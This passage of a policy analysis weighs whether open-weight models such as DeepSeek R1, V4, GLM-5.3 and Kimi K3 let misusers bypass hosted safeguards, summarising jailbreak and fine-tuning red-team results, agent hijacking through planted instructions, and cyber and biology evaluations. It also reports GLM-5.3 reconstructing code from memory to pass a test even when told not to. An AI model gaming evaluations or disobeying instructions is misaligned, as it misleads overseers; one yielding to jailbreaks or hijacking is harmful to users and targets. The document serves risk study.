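Another advantage of non-public tests is that developers can't train on them, even by accident. For R1, DeepSeek searched its training data for passages that matched test questions and removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. It concedes that this method misses paraphrases and that its training data may still contain material from benchmarks released before 2024.

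An independent comparison, the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?*, also found that the gap depends on whether the test is public. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on its 8 private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 months behind on its 9 public ones. The post also found that the gap was smallest around the time of R1. By Raschka's measure, however, both Llama 3.1 and K3.1 Pro came closer on release than R1 did.

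Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index, up from three in an earlier estimate. The individual scores behind this average are uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, with a plausible range of 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 (158.2), which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

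Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses a different method to estimate the lag at 4.4 months. It draws on data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task a model can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. Mozilla found that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a lag of 4.4 months means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open ones can. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so any bias it has runs the opposite way from the US government's.

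Results on non-public tests seem more relevant to misuse, because a misuser needs a model that can handle an unfamiliar target or problem, and success on well-known test questions is weak evidence of that. V4's lag behind the frontier is therefore probably closer to eight months than two for this purpose, though a misuser whose task resembles the public benchmarks would notice a much smaller difference.

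### Late 2026

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the public closed models with 368 points on the Progress Index, according to Raschka. The Chinese model K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind the closed models. Without the Chinese releases, open-weight models would have trailed by nearly six months instead of three.

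K3.1 Pro had also passed some well-known closed models. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's other main ranking, the Intelligence Index. According to Mozilla, closed models held the top four places on that index at the start of September, and open models held the next four. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

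Moonshot's published scores deserve the same caution as DeepSeek's for V4. Even the independent three-month figure isn't directly comparable with CAISI's eight months because it comes from a different index and model, so the drop from eight to three doesn't show that Chinese companies closed most of the gap between May and December.

Raschka notes that the American laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. Those models would matter in a comparison of the companies' research, but they make little difference to the substitution argument because misusers can't use them. For that argument, the right comparison is with the closed models that people can use.

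### Why the lag does not settle the first premise

The lag of a few months is an average over many skills. A misuser needs particular ones, so the average is weaker support than it may seem for the premise that open models are good enough. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a longer lag on hacking tests than Epoch AI found overall. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking data from the model's training.

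Models with equal scores may not be equally useful, either. Nathan Lambert, who gave the Harvard lecture, argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that closed models tend to be more robust and more generally useful than open models with similar scores. SemiAnalysis similarly notes that R1 saw little economically valuable use despite its scores, but it thinks the newer GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding and agent tasks as closed models. If so, open models have become much more useful since January 2025, even though their lag in months has changed little.

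#### Hardware

The estimates above describe the largest open models, which few people can run themselves. K3.1 Pro needs about 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. It uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for each token, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). That reduces the calculation needed, but all the parameters still have to be in memory for the model to run at a useful speed. CAISI ran the smaller V4 on rented Nvidia H200 and B200 chips. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding K3.1 Pro's weights alone would take 20 of them. Compression could halve that number but would probably reduce quality somewhat.

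Someone who wants to misuse the model can avoid the hardware problem by paying a company to run it. Kimi K3 was on sale to Microsoft's cloud customers within weeks of its release (TechNode, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry*, 2026). But a company is then monitoring them again.

The alternative is a smaller model. In its release notice, DeepSeek (2025) described the 32- and 70-billion-parameter versions of R1 as on par with o1-mini, a cheaper version of o1. The 32-billion-parameter version fits on one high-end graphics card when compressed. For people who run a model at home, the gap to the frontier is therefore larger than any of these estimates.

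#### Harms that need less than the frontier

The gap to the frontier doesn't matter for some harms. A fraudster who needs fluent, personalised emails in several languages can manage with a model well below the best. Some technical work doesn't need the best model either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes how GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

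The value of a hosted model's safeguards against a particular harm depends on whether open models have passed the level of ability that the harm requires. If only the newest hosted models have reached that level, the lag roughly indicates how long their safeguards will keep their full value. A lag of three months gives defenders little time to prepare, while eight months might let them find and repair many of the weaknesses that the new models can exploit.

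## How weak did red-teamers find the safeguards of these models?

The second premise of the substitution argument is that an open-weight model's safeguards are weak, or that users can remove them. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its faults, have tested many times whether the safeguards are weak. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers under a given attack. For R1, the published figures run from 0% to 100%, and much of that spread comes from how the testers chose their requests, attacks and judges. R1's safeguards were poor, but so were those of several American models of the time.

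### The first tests of R1

Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published the best-known test of R1's safeguards on 31 January 2025, eleven days after the model's release. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. A program searched for a jailbreak for each request, and people helped check that the answers complied. The program succeeded with all 50 requests, and the assessment cost less than $50.

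*Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) reports that attacks on o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, succeeded for 26% of requests, or 13 of 50. With a sample this small, o1-preview's true rate across HarmBench could plausibly be between about 16% and 40%. R1's is very unlikely to be below 94%, so the difference between the two models is real.

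But o1-preview was the best performer in the test. Cisco's chart also shows Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model, at 96%, only two requests behind R1, and GPT-4o at 86%. These results give little support to Cisco's suggestion that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have compromised R1's safety, since models from much better-funded American companies did almost as badly. GPT-4o is also a hosted model, and in January 2025 someone it refused could usually have got an answer from it with a jailbreak, without switching to another model.

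Three days later, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, published *Illusory Safety*, which tested a different kind of attack. They fine-tuned four models, which means they trained the finished models further on examples they chose. One was the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. The others were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, closed models whose developers let customers fine-tune them. Before fine-tuning, all four refused almost every harmful request, and none scored above 6% on a harmfulness scale that accounts for how specific and convincing an answer is. Afterwards, all four scored above 80%.

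Keeping the weights private therefore did not protect a model if the company let customers retrain it. But Murphy and colleagues point out that a simple filter on the answers would have stopped these attacks, though perhaps not more sophisticated ones. The operators of the closed models could add such a filter, an option DeepSeek lacked for downloaded copies.

### DeepSeek's own figures

DeepSeek's paper on R1 includes a safety report that is more critical of the model than one might expect from its developer. The company randomly combined its 1,120 in-house test questions with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232. GPT-4o then classified each response as safe, unsafe or a rejection.

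| Model | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, with jailbreaks | Rejected, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's risk control | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion parameters) | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

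R1's safety deteriorated far more under attack than any other model's. But behind the risk control system on DeepSeek's own service, R1 gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than any of the American models. Almost all of its protection against jailbreaks came from that system.

The figures for other companies' models include whatever safeguards those companies add, while "R1 alone" has only its refusal training, so the rows are not strictly comparable. This is still the right comparison for the substitution argument, because a person who moves from ChatGPT to a self-hosted R1 loses ChatGPT's filters.

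DeepSeek also ran HarmBench without jailbreaks. R1 alone scored 35% for safety, compared with 84% for o1. DeepSeek said R1 did badly on requests that infringe intellectual property, for example by supplying the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". When DeepSeek left R1's chain of thought out of the assessment, the score rose to 58%, so roughly a third of the failures were only in the reasoning. Those failures still matter for misuse, because R1 shows its reasoning to the user.

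### R1, V3 and the language of the request

R1 and V3 were trained from the same base model, so comparing them gives some idea of how reasoning training affected the safeguards. Of four teams that compared them, three, including DeepSeek, found that R1 gave more harmful answers to plain requests.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) provides the second comparison, using 200 HarmBench requests and Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, to judge the responses. R1 gave harmful responses to 30.0% of the requests and V3 to 18.0%. The gap was widest in the category for chemical and biological weapons and drugs, at 46.4% for R1 and 3.6% for V3, although each of the six categories had only a few dozen requests.

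The same test included two small American open-weight models, which were much safer than R1 on plain requests. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to 13.5% of these requests and Google's Gemma-2-9B to 0.5%, or one request. Jailbreaks raised Gemma's rate to 73.0%, close to the rates for V3 (66.0%), R1 (72.5%) and Llama (76.0%).

*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe responses as OpenAI's o3-mini, a hosted reasoning model. In the same comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-4o also gave fewer unsafe responses than R1, but the older GPT-3.5 may have given more.

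*Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is the third comparison of R1 with V3. The team wrote 3,100 test cases in Chinese and English, based on a Chinese safety standard for generative AI services. English requests succeeded more often than Chinese ones, by an average of 21.7 percentage points across the two models, and nearly all of that difference came from R1. Averaged over the four categories the team scored, R1's success rate was 22.5% in Chinese and 62.2% in English, while V3's was 9.3% in Chinese and 12.9% in English.

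If this is right, R1 was much less safe in English than tests in Chinese would suggest. But DeepSeek tested R1 in 50 languages and found none in which it was especially weak, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Many of the cases that Ying and colleagues used concern discrimination, commercial misconduct or breaches of "core socialist values", so the averages are weak evidence of how readily a model would help with weapons or hacking.

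The team also tested other Chinese models in Chinese, and the results varied widely even within one company. The rate was 3.6% for Alibaba's hosted model Qwen-Max and 26.6% for its open-weight reasoning model QwQ-32B.

The exception among the four teams is a group at China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, used only Chinese questions and no special jailbreaks. R1 refused 67.6% of the risky questions, more than V3's 59.8%, and by the team's criteria all its answers to the rest were harmless. The team still criticised R1 for refusing too little, particularly on questions about discrimination, where it refused only 32%.

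### What an attack success rate measures

The results for R1 without DeepSeek's risk control look like this side by side:

| Test | Requests | Plain requests | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 50 from HarmBench | not reported | 100% |
| DeepSeek, HarmBench | HarmBench, including copyright | 65% | not reported |
| *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* | 200 from HarmBench | 30.0% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek, in-house | 1,120 in Chinese and English | 25.2% | 85.9% |
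| Ying and colleagues, English | based on a Chinese standard | 62.2% | mostly 85–95% |
| Ying and colleagues, Chinese | based on a Chinese standard | 22.5% | mostly 80–90% |
| Zhang and colleagues | risky questions in Chinese | 0% | not reported |

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often compare attack success rates when they shouldn't. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability that depends on the kinds of requests the attacker makes, what counts as success, and conditions such as the attacker's resources and knowledge of the system. If two rates differ in these respects, comparing them may be as uninformative as comparing one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate.

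The number of attempts is a good example. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, a tester who tries each request once will report a rate of about 20%, while one who tries it ten times and counts any success will report about 89%. Cisco's program counted a request as a success if it found any jailbreak that worked, whereas DeepSeek combined questions and jailbreaks at random. Cisco's figure is closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve, and DeepSeek's is closer to what a careless attacker could.

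Which model appears safer can depend on the jailbreaks used. With DeepSeek's collection of jailbreaks, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time and V3 36.4%. With the jailbreaks that Ying and colleagues used, V3 did worse than R1, with rates of 95% to 100% in many categories, so neither result shows which model resists jailbreaks better overall.

Results also depend on the judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as a success. DeepSeek found that a small judge model gave unreliable results on HarmBench and used GPT-4o instead. One of Murphy and colleagues' fine-tuned versions of the 70-billion-parameter model looked like their most successful attack, because it scored over 93% for harmfulness and refused only 1.7% of requests. When they read its answers, they found that the fine-tuning had wiped out the model's reasoning and made its answers much worse. An automated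 judge had given the model a high score for its willingness to answer and had not detected this decline.

An attack success rate only counts how often a model complies, which is its main limitation for anyone interested in actual harm. It doesn't measure whether the answer is correct, whether the person could act on it, or whether a search engine would have found the same information. Song lyrics and instructions for a weapon each count as one success. In the formula for harm prevented, the rate is some evidence of how easily a misuser can get an open model to cooperate, but very little evidence of o, the harm they then do with it.

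Comparisons within a single test are more reliable, because the requests and the judge are usually the same for every model. Early comparisons of this kind suggest that R1 did clearly worse than the best hosted reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, but not clearly worse under attack than other open-weight models, including American ones.

### From R1-0528 to GLM-5.2

Testers also found DeepSeek's later models very easy to jailbreak. NIST reports that CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique on three DeepSeek models in September 2025. The most secure of them, an update of R1 called R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. According to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025), CAISI ran the weights itself. The DeepSeek results therefore don't reflect any filters on the company's own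 service.

The 94% figure depends as much on the attack as on the model. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) gives R1-0528 a success score of only 39.6% with jailbreaks and 30.0% without. But the gap between 94% and 8% is hard to dismiss, because both figures come from the same evaluation. It is also far larger than the gap between R1 and GPT-4o in Cisco's test, which suggests that the leading American models had become harder to jailbreak between the two tests.

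#### Agent hijacking

CAISI also tested the models as agents, programs that carry out tasks such as handling email on a user's behalf. In a hijacking attack, an attacker plants malicious instructions in data that the agent will read. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents based on frontier American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login credentials. Ticong reports that agents using DeepSeek's model tried to send out two-factor authentication codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for those using American models.

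A jailbreak helps the user to harm others, whereas a hijacking lets an outsider harm the user, though news coverage tends to report both as "security". Poor resistance to hijacking is a good reason for a company not to run its email through a DeepSeek agent. It doesn't make the model a better alternative for a criminal whom hosted models have refused, because the criminal's own agent could be hijacked just as easily.

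#### DeepSeek V4 Pro

In May 2026, shortly after DeepSeek V4 Pro was released, FAR.AI tested it with requests concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). V4 refused every plain request. The testers then tried three attacks, and success rates were 98% to 100% in every area. The attacks took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours, and none required expertise in machine learning.

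This result is more worrying than another high percentage would be, partly because V4 kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken. The caveat about willing but useless answers therefore applies less here. The team also used DeepSeek's official API. DeepSeek had reported that its risk control system kept R1's rate of unsafe answers to jailbreaks down to 4.3%, so either the company did not apply an equivalent system to V4's API or the new attacks got past it.

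V4 gave no unsafe answers to the plain requests it was tested on. That looks like progress over R1, which gave unsafe answers to a quarter or more of plain requests in several tests, although the requests were different. V4's safeguards stop people who ask once and give up, but they did not stop someone willing to spend 15 minutes trying to get past them.

#### GLM-5.2

The most encouraging result for a Chinese open-weight model is in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026). CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an openly malicious purpose, and tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model to find the one that worked best. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests even under the best jailbreak. The jailbreak also tended to make its answers less detailed, which a count of successes would not show. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI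 used software to develop new hijacking attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

GLM-5.2's safeguards were weak in other respects. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits, with no malicious purpose stated, and it never refused. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not refuse such work either. GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to recognise malicious wording more than dangerous work, and a competent hacker does not need to state a malicious purpose. On sensitive biological questions, GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. CAISI scored those answers for compliance and detail but not for accuracy, so it is unclear how much they would have helped anyone.

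CAISI tested the American models with their operators' safeguards switched on and the Chinese models as downloaded. Some of the remaining gap therefore comes from those safeguards rather than from the models themselves. But this can't explain GLM-5.2's improvement over other Chinese models, because CAISI ran them all in the same way. That improvement shows that a developer of open-weight models can train in better resistance to jailbreaks.

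### Refusals that the user can remove

Nearly all of these tests attacked the models through prompts. Someone who self-hosts a model can use an uncensored variant instead, so CAISI describes its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model.

A pilot benchmark from July 2026 tested 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, on terrorism-related requests. It collected nearly 2,500 responses, with one attempt per request and no jailbreaks. The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they warned the user but supplied the material anyway, which a careless judge might have counted as a refusal. About a third of all responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would have produced. Two uncensored variants in the sample complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

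Among the models with their safeguards intact, Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic's Claude refused most reliably, and the Chinese developer MiniMax came close behind. The more and less reliable models did not divide into open and closed, or into Chinese and Western.

Premise 2 is therefore true, though the famous percentages are not the main reason. For self-hosting, it would be true even if Cisco had found a success rate of 0%. However, removing the refusals can damage the model, as it did in one of FAR.AI's experiments, so an uncensored copy is not always as capable as the original.

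The percentages matter more for people who use the model through a service, as a typical misuser of the largest models would. If the model resisted jailbreaks well and the provider added a good filter, that person would have to rent hardware and find or make an uncensored copy, or settle for a small model. Robust refusals would weaken premise 3 by making it harder to switch, though they can't make premise 2 false. GLM-5.2 moved slightly toward such refusals, but V4 Pro did not.

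In early 2025, a misuser often gained very little by switching from a closed model to R1, because GPT-4o was almost as easy to jailbreak and fine-tuning could remove the refusals from closed models too. By September 2025, when CAISI found the American models far harder to jailbreak than R1-0528, a misuser had a much stronger reason to switch.

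## How much does the remaining gap matter for cyberattacks and biological weapons?

If a hosted model refuses to help someone, an open model that complies is of little use to them unless it can do the job. Hosted safeguards mainly target cyberattacks and biological weapons, so premise 1, that an open model is good enough, matters most for them. In July 2026, the best open-weight model failed every time British and American testers asked it to turn a known software flaw into a full attack. By October, Japanese testers had found another open-weight model that succeeded several times. In biology, the gap was already small in 2025, but the evidence is older and comes from written tests.

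### Short tasks and a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, is AISI's first public estimate of how far open models lag, and covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Of these, 18 suit a technically trained person with little knowledge of security, 25 require one to three years of experience in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and 8 require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had been the best hacking models four months earlier. V4 Pro matched Claude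 Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test, "The Last Ones", simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, each of which depends on earlier ones, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it was new.

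AISI concludes that open models trail closed models by 4 to 7 months in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. It trusts the 4-month figure more because that figure comes from many short tasks, while the 7-month figure comes from only a few simulated networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls halfway through a network lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long task.

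A four-month lag can still mean a large difference in ability. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured, and GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 about equal to Opus 4.6 in hacking. On a test of writing attack code, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview scored 57%.

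The open models were cheaper to run. At the developers' listed prices, one full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models in each pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4 Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open models through other companies, so real costs may differ. Someone could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, which helps if V4 Pro has some chance of succeeding.

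### Kimi K3

Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, just before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) uses the same simulated network and ExploitBench, the test of writing attack code.

ExploitBench has 41 tasks based on known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In each task, the model gets a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. A weak exploit only crashes the program. Better ones read and change its memory, and the most powerful let the attacker run any code they like (arbitrary code execution). The score is the share of 16 such capabilities that the model demonstrates, averaged over the tasks.

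| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | not given as a single figure |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | not reported | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete runs on the network | not reported | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

K3 did clearly better than GLM-5.2 and clearly worse than the best hosted models. Even so, UK AISI and CAISI take its single complete run as evidence that it can attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own once someone has given it access. But the simulated network has no defenders, setting off alarms carries no penalty, and the designers made sure that a path to the goal exists.

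Ten runs are too few to estimate K3's success rate precisely, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, an attacker who can try ten times has about a 65% chance of at least one success. Whether they can try ten times depends on the attack. Someone who writes an exploit on their own computer can fail many times without anyone noticing, but repeated failures inside a company's network may alert its security staff.

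UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards, such as classifiers, to measure the most the models could do. Ordinary customers use these models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The comparison therefore overstates the practical gap for someone choosing between a guarded hosted model and K3, since the hosted model may refuse tasks it could do better. But it is the right comparison for judging the safeguards' value, which depends on how much harm the hosted model could do without them.

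### GLM-5.3

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August, and it soon achieved what K3 had not. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute tested it on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 reached the highest of five levels on 8 of the 41 tasks and achieved arbitrary code execution on 7 of those 8. GLM-5.2 never reached that level, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached it once.

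The Japanese and American results on ExploitBench are roughly consistent:

| Model | CAISI | Japan's AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 33% |
| Mythos Preview | 57% | not reported |
| GLM-5.3 | about 61% (best of three attempts) | 52% (one attempt) |

CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 is higher than a single attempt would typically give, because it counts the best of three. Even so, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an open model had come close to it on this test.

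The Japanese institute nearly reached the opposite conclusion. In its first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, less than GLM-5.2. The testers found in the logs that the model had never submitted anything to the scoring tool on 32 of the 41 tasks. They then changed three settings for how their software handles the model's reasoning, including whether it passes earlier reasoning back to the model. Submissions rose from 19 to 181, and the average score rose to 8.34. The testers changed all three at once, so they don't know which one mattered.

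A low score for an open model may therefore reflect the tester's set-up, and an attacker who has the weights can adjust it indefinitely. K3's zero could be an underestimate for the same reason. Irregular, a company that tests how well AI models can hack, ran its own copy of K3 and found that it could solve some self-contained tasks, including browser attacks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* does not give enough detail to show whether these tasks were as hard as those in ExploitBench.

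Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3, which produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Anthropic's own account, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), adds that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells hosted models and benefits if people see open ones as dangerous, but the Japanese institute has no such interest and its results point the same way.

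#### What an exploit for V8 is worth

These scores don't mean that GLM-5.3 can take over a computer through Chrome. The Japanese institute ran V8 by itself, without the sandbox that confines code in the real browser. An attacker would need a second exploit to escape the sandbox. The flaws were also public, so the model's training data may have included analyses of them, or even working exploits.

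Irregular found direct evidence that memory helped GLM-5.3 find software flaws. Its researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). In roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which helped it spot or confirm the change. It often did this even when told not to.

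That makes the test a poor measure of GLM-5.3's ability to find flaws in code it has never seen, such as a company's private software. This limitation matters less if an attacker's target runs well-known open-source programs, because the model will have memorized that code too. Irregular has also seen hosted models recall memorized code, so memorization doesn't obviously exaggerate GLM-5.3's ability relative to theirs.

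SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports Z.AI's claim that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 real software projects, some of them about 40 years old. If most of these vulnerabilities were previously unknown, the model can do more than recall known flaws. The article also reports that GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models on CyberGym, a bug-finding test, but did less well on other security and coding tests.

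This unevenness may explain why estimates of GLM-5.3's lag differ. AsiaOne reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, put the model about four months behind in hacking. Barry put it six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index, which combines several hacking tests. A model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting bugs will look closer to the frontier on tests of those skills than on a broad average.

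### Attacks with many stages

A working exploit is one part of an attack. The attacker still has to get into a network, move between machines, find and extract the valuable data, and recover when something fails. Open models have been weaker at these steps.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI was about to release, as good at hacking as they could. Further training on 264 competition-style hacking puzzles made little difference. On five simulated networks in OpenAI's August 2025 tests, every version of gpt-oss scored 0% without hints, and so did OpenAI's hosted model o3. Most failures happened because the model ran slow commands, used its tools badly or stopped too early, which had little to do with security.

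This helps explain why open models later became better at hacking so quickly. If their weakness was carrying out long tasks, a developer could improve their hacking without intending to, by making them better agents in general.

Irregular's CyScenarioBench contains attack scenarios based on real incidents, with many stages that depend on earlier ones. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model had solved any of these scenarios. Hosted models began to solve them in early 2026. GLM-5.2 still solved none, although Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) rates its technical skill on short tasks as comparable to that of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. It often completed the first stage and then failed to build on it. K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a scenario.

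GLM-5.3 solved 3 of 13 scenarios at least once and refused none. According to Pogorelec, the model broke into an application, used it to reach internal services, coordinated several machines, and wrote and repaired its own tools to extract the target data. GPT-6 Astra, a hosted OpenAI model, solved 9 of 10 scenarios in a separate assessment. AsiaOne warns that the two sets of tests were not identical, but the scenarios would have to differ greatly to explain a gap that large.

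Open models have achieved less on real systems. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a test on phones, databases and online services with their normal defences in place. The systems contain no planted flaws, and the model isn't told where to look. GLM-5.2 and K3 both made some progress but solved nothing. Irregular concludes that the best hosted models have a clear advantage on the hardest tests, mainly because they are more reliable over long operations.

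K3.1 Pro has the best general scores of any open model, but an attacker may not choose it, because Moonshot removed hacking data from its training.

#### Who benefits from an unreliable model

A model that gets stuck at step 17 of 32 helps an expert much more than a beginner. The expert can work out why it is stuck, do the next step by hand and let it continue. K3 may therefore be nearly as useful to an expert as a hosted model, and a hosted model's refusal may achieve little. A beginner needs the model to complete every step by itself, which K3 did once in ten attempts and the best hosted models did six or seven times.

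For complex attacks, hosted safeguards therefore prevent most harm among people with little skill. K3 rarely finished a simulated attack on a network with no defenders, even though it is far larger than the models people run at home. For this kind of attack, that makes it doubtful that an unskilled hacker could now break into companies with Qwen 3.6 instead of hosted models, as Tom Uren claims. Many real break-ins, though, are simpler than the simulated one.

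### Biological weapons

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss also tested biology. The company rates a model's biological capability "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. In August 2025, OpenAI judged o3 to be below that level but was treating ChatGPT Agent, a hosted model released in July, as High.

Wallace and colleagues studied how dangerous a skilled group with a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars could make gpt-oss. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero and hardly changed its general ability. Then they trained it on biology questions and on using a web browser for research. They compared the retrained model with o3 and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

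| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Long answers about the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab procedures | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

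SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with a browser. So a few months after o3's release, Chinese open models were already close to it on written biology tests. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what people could already get, and released it.

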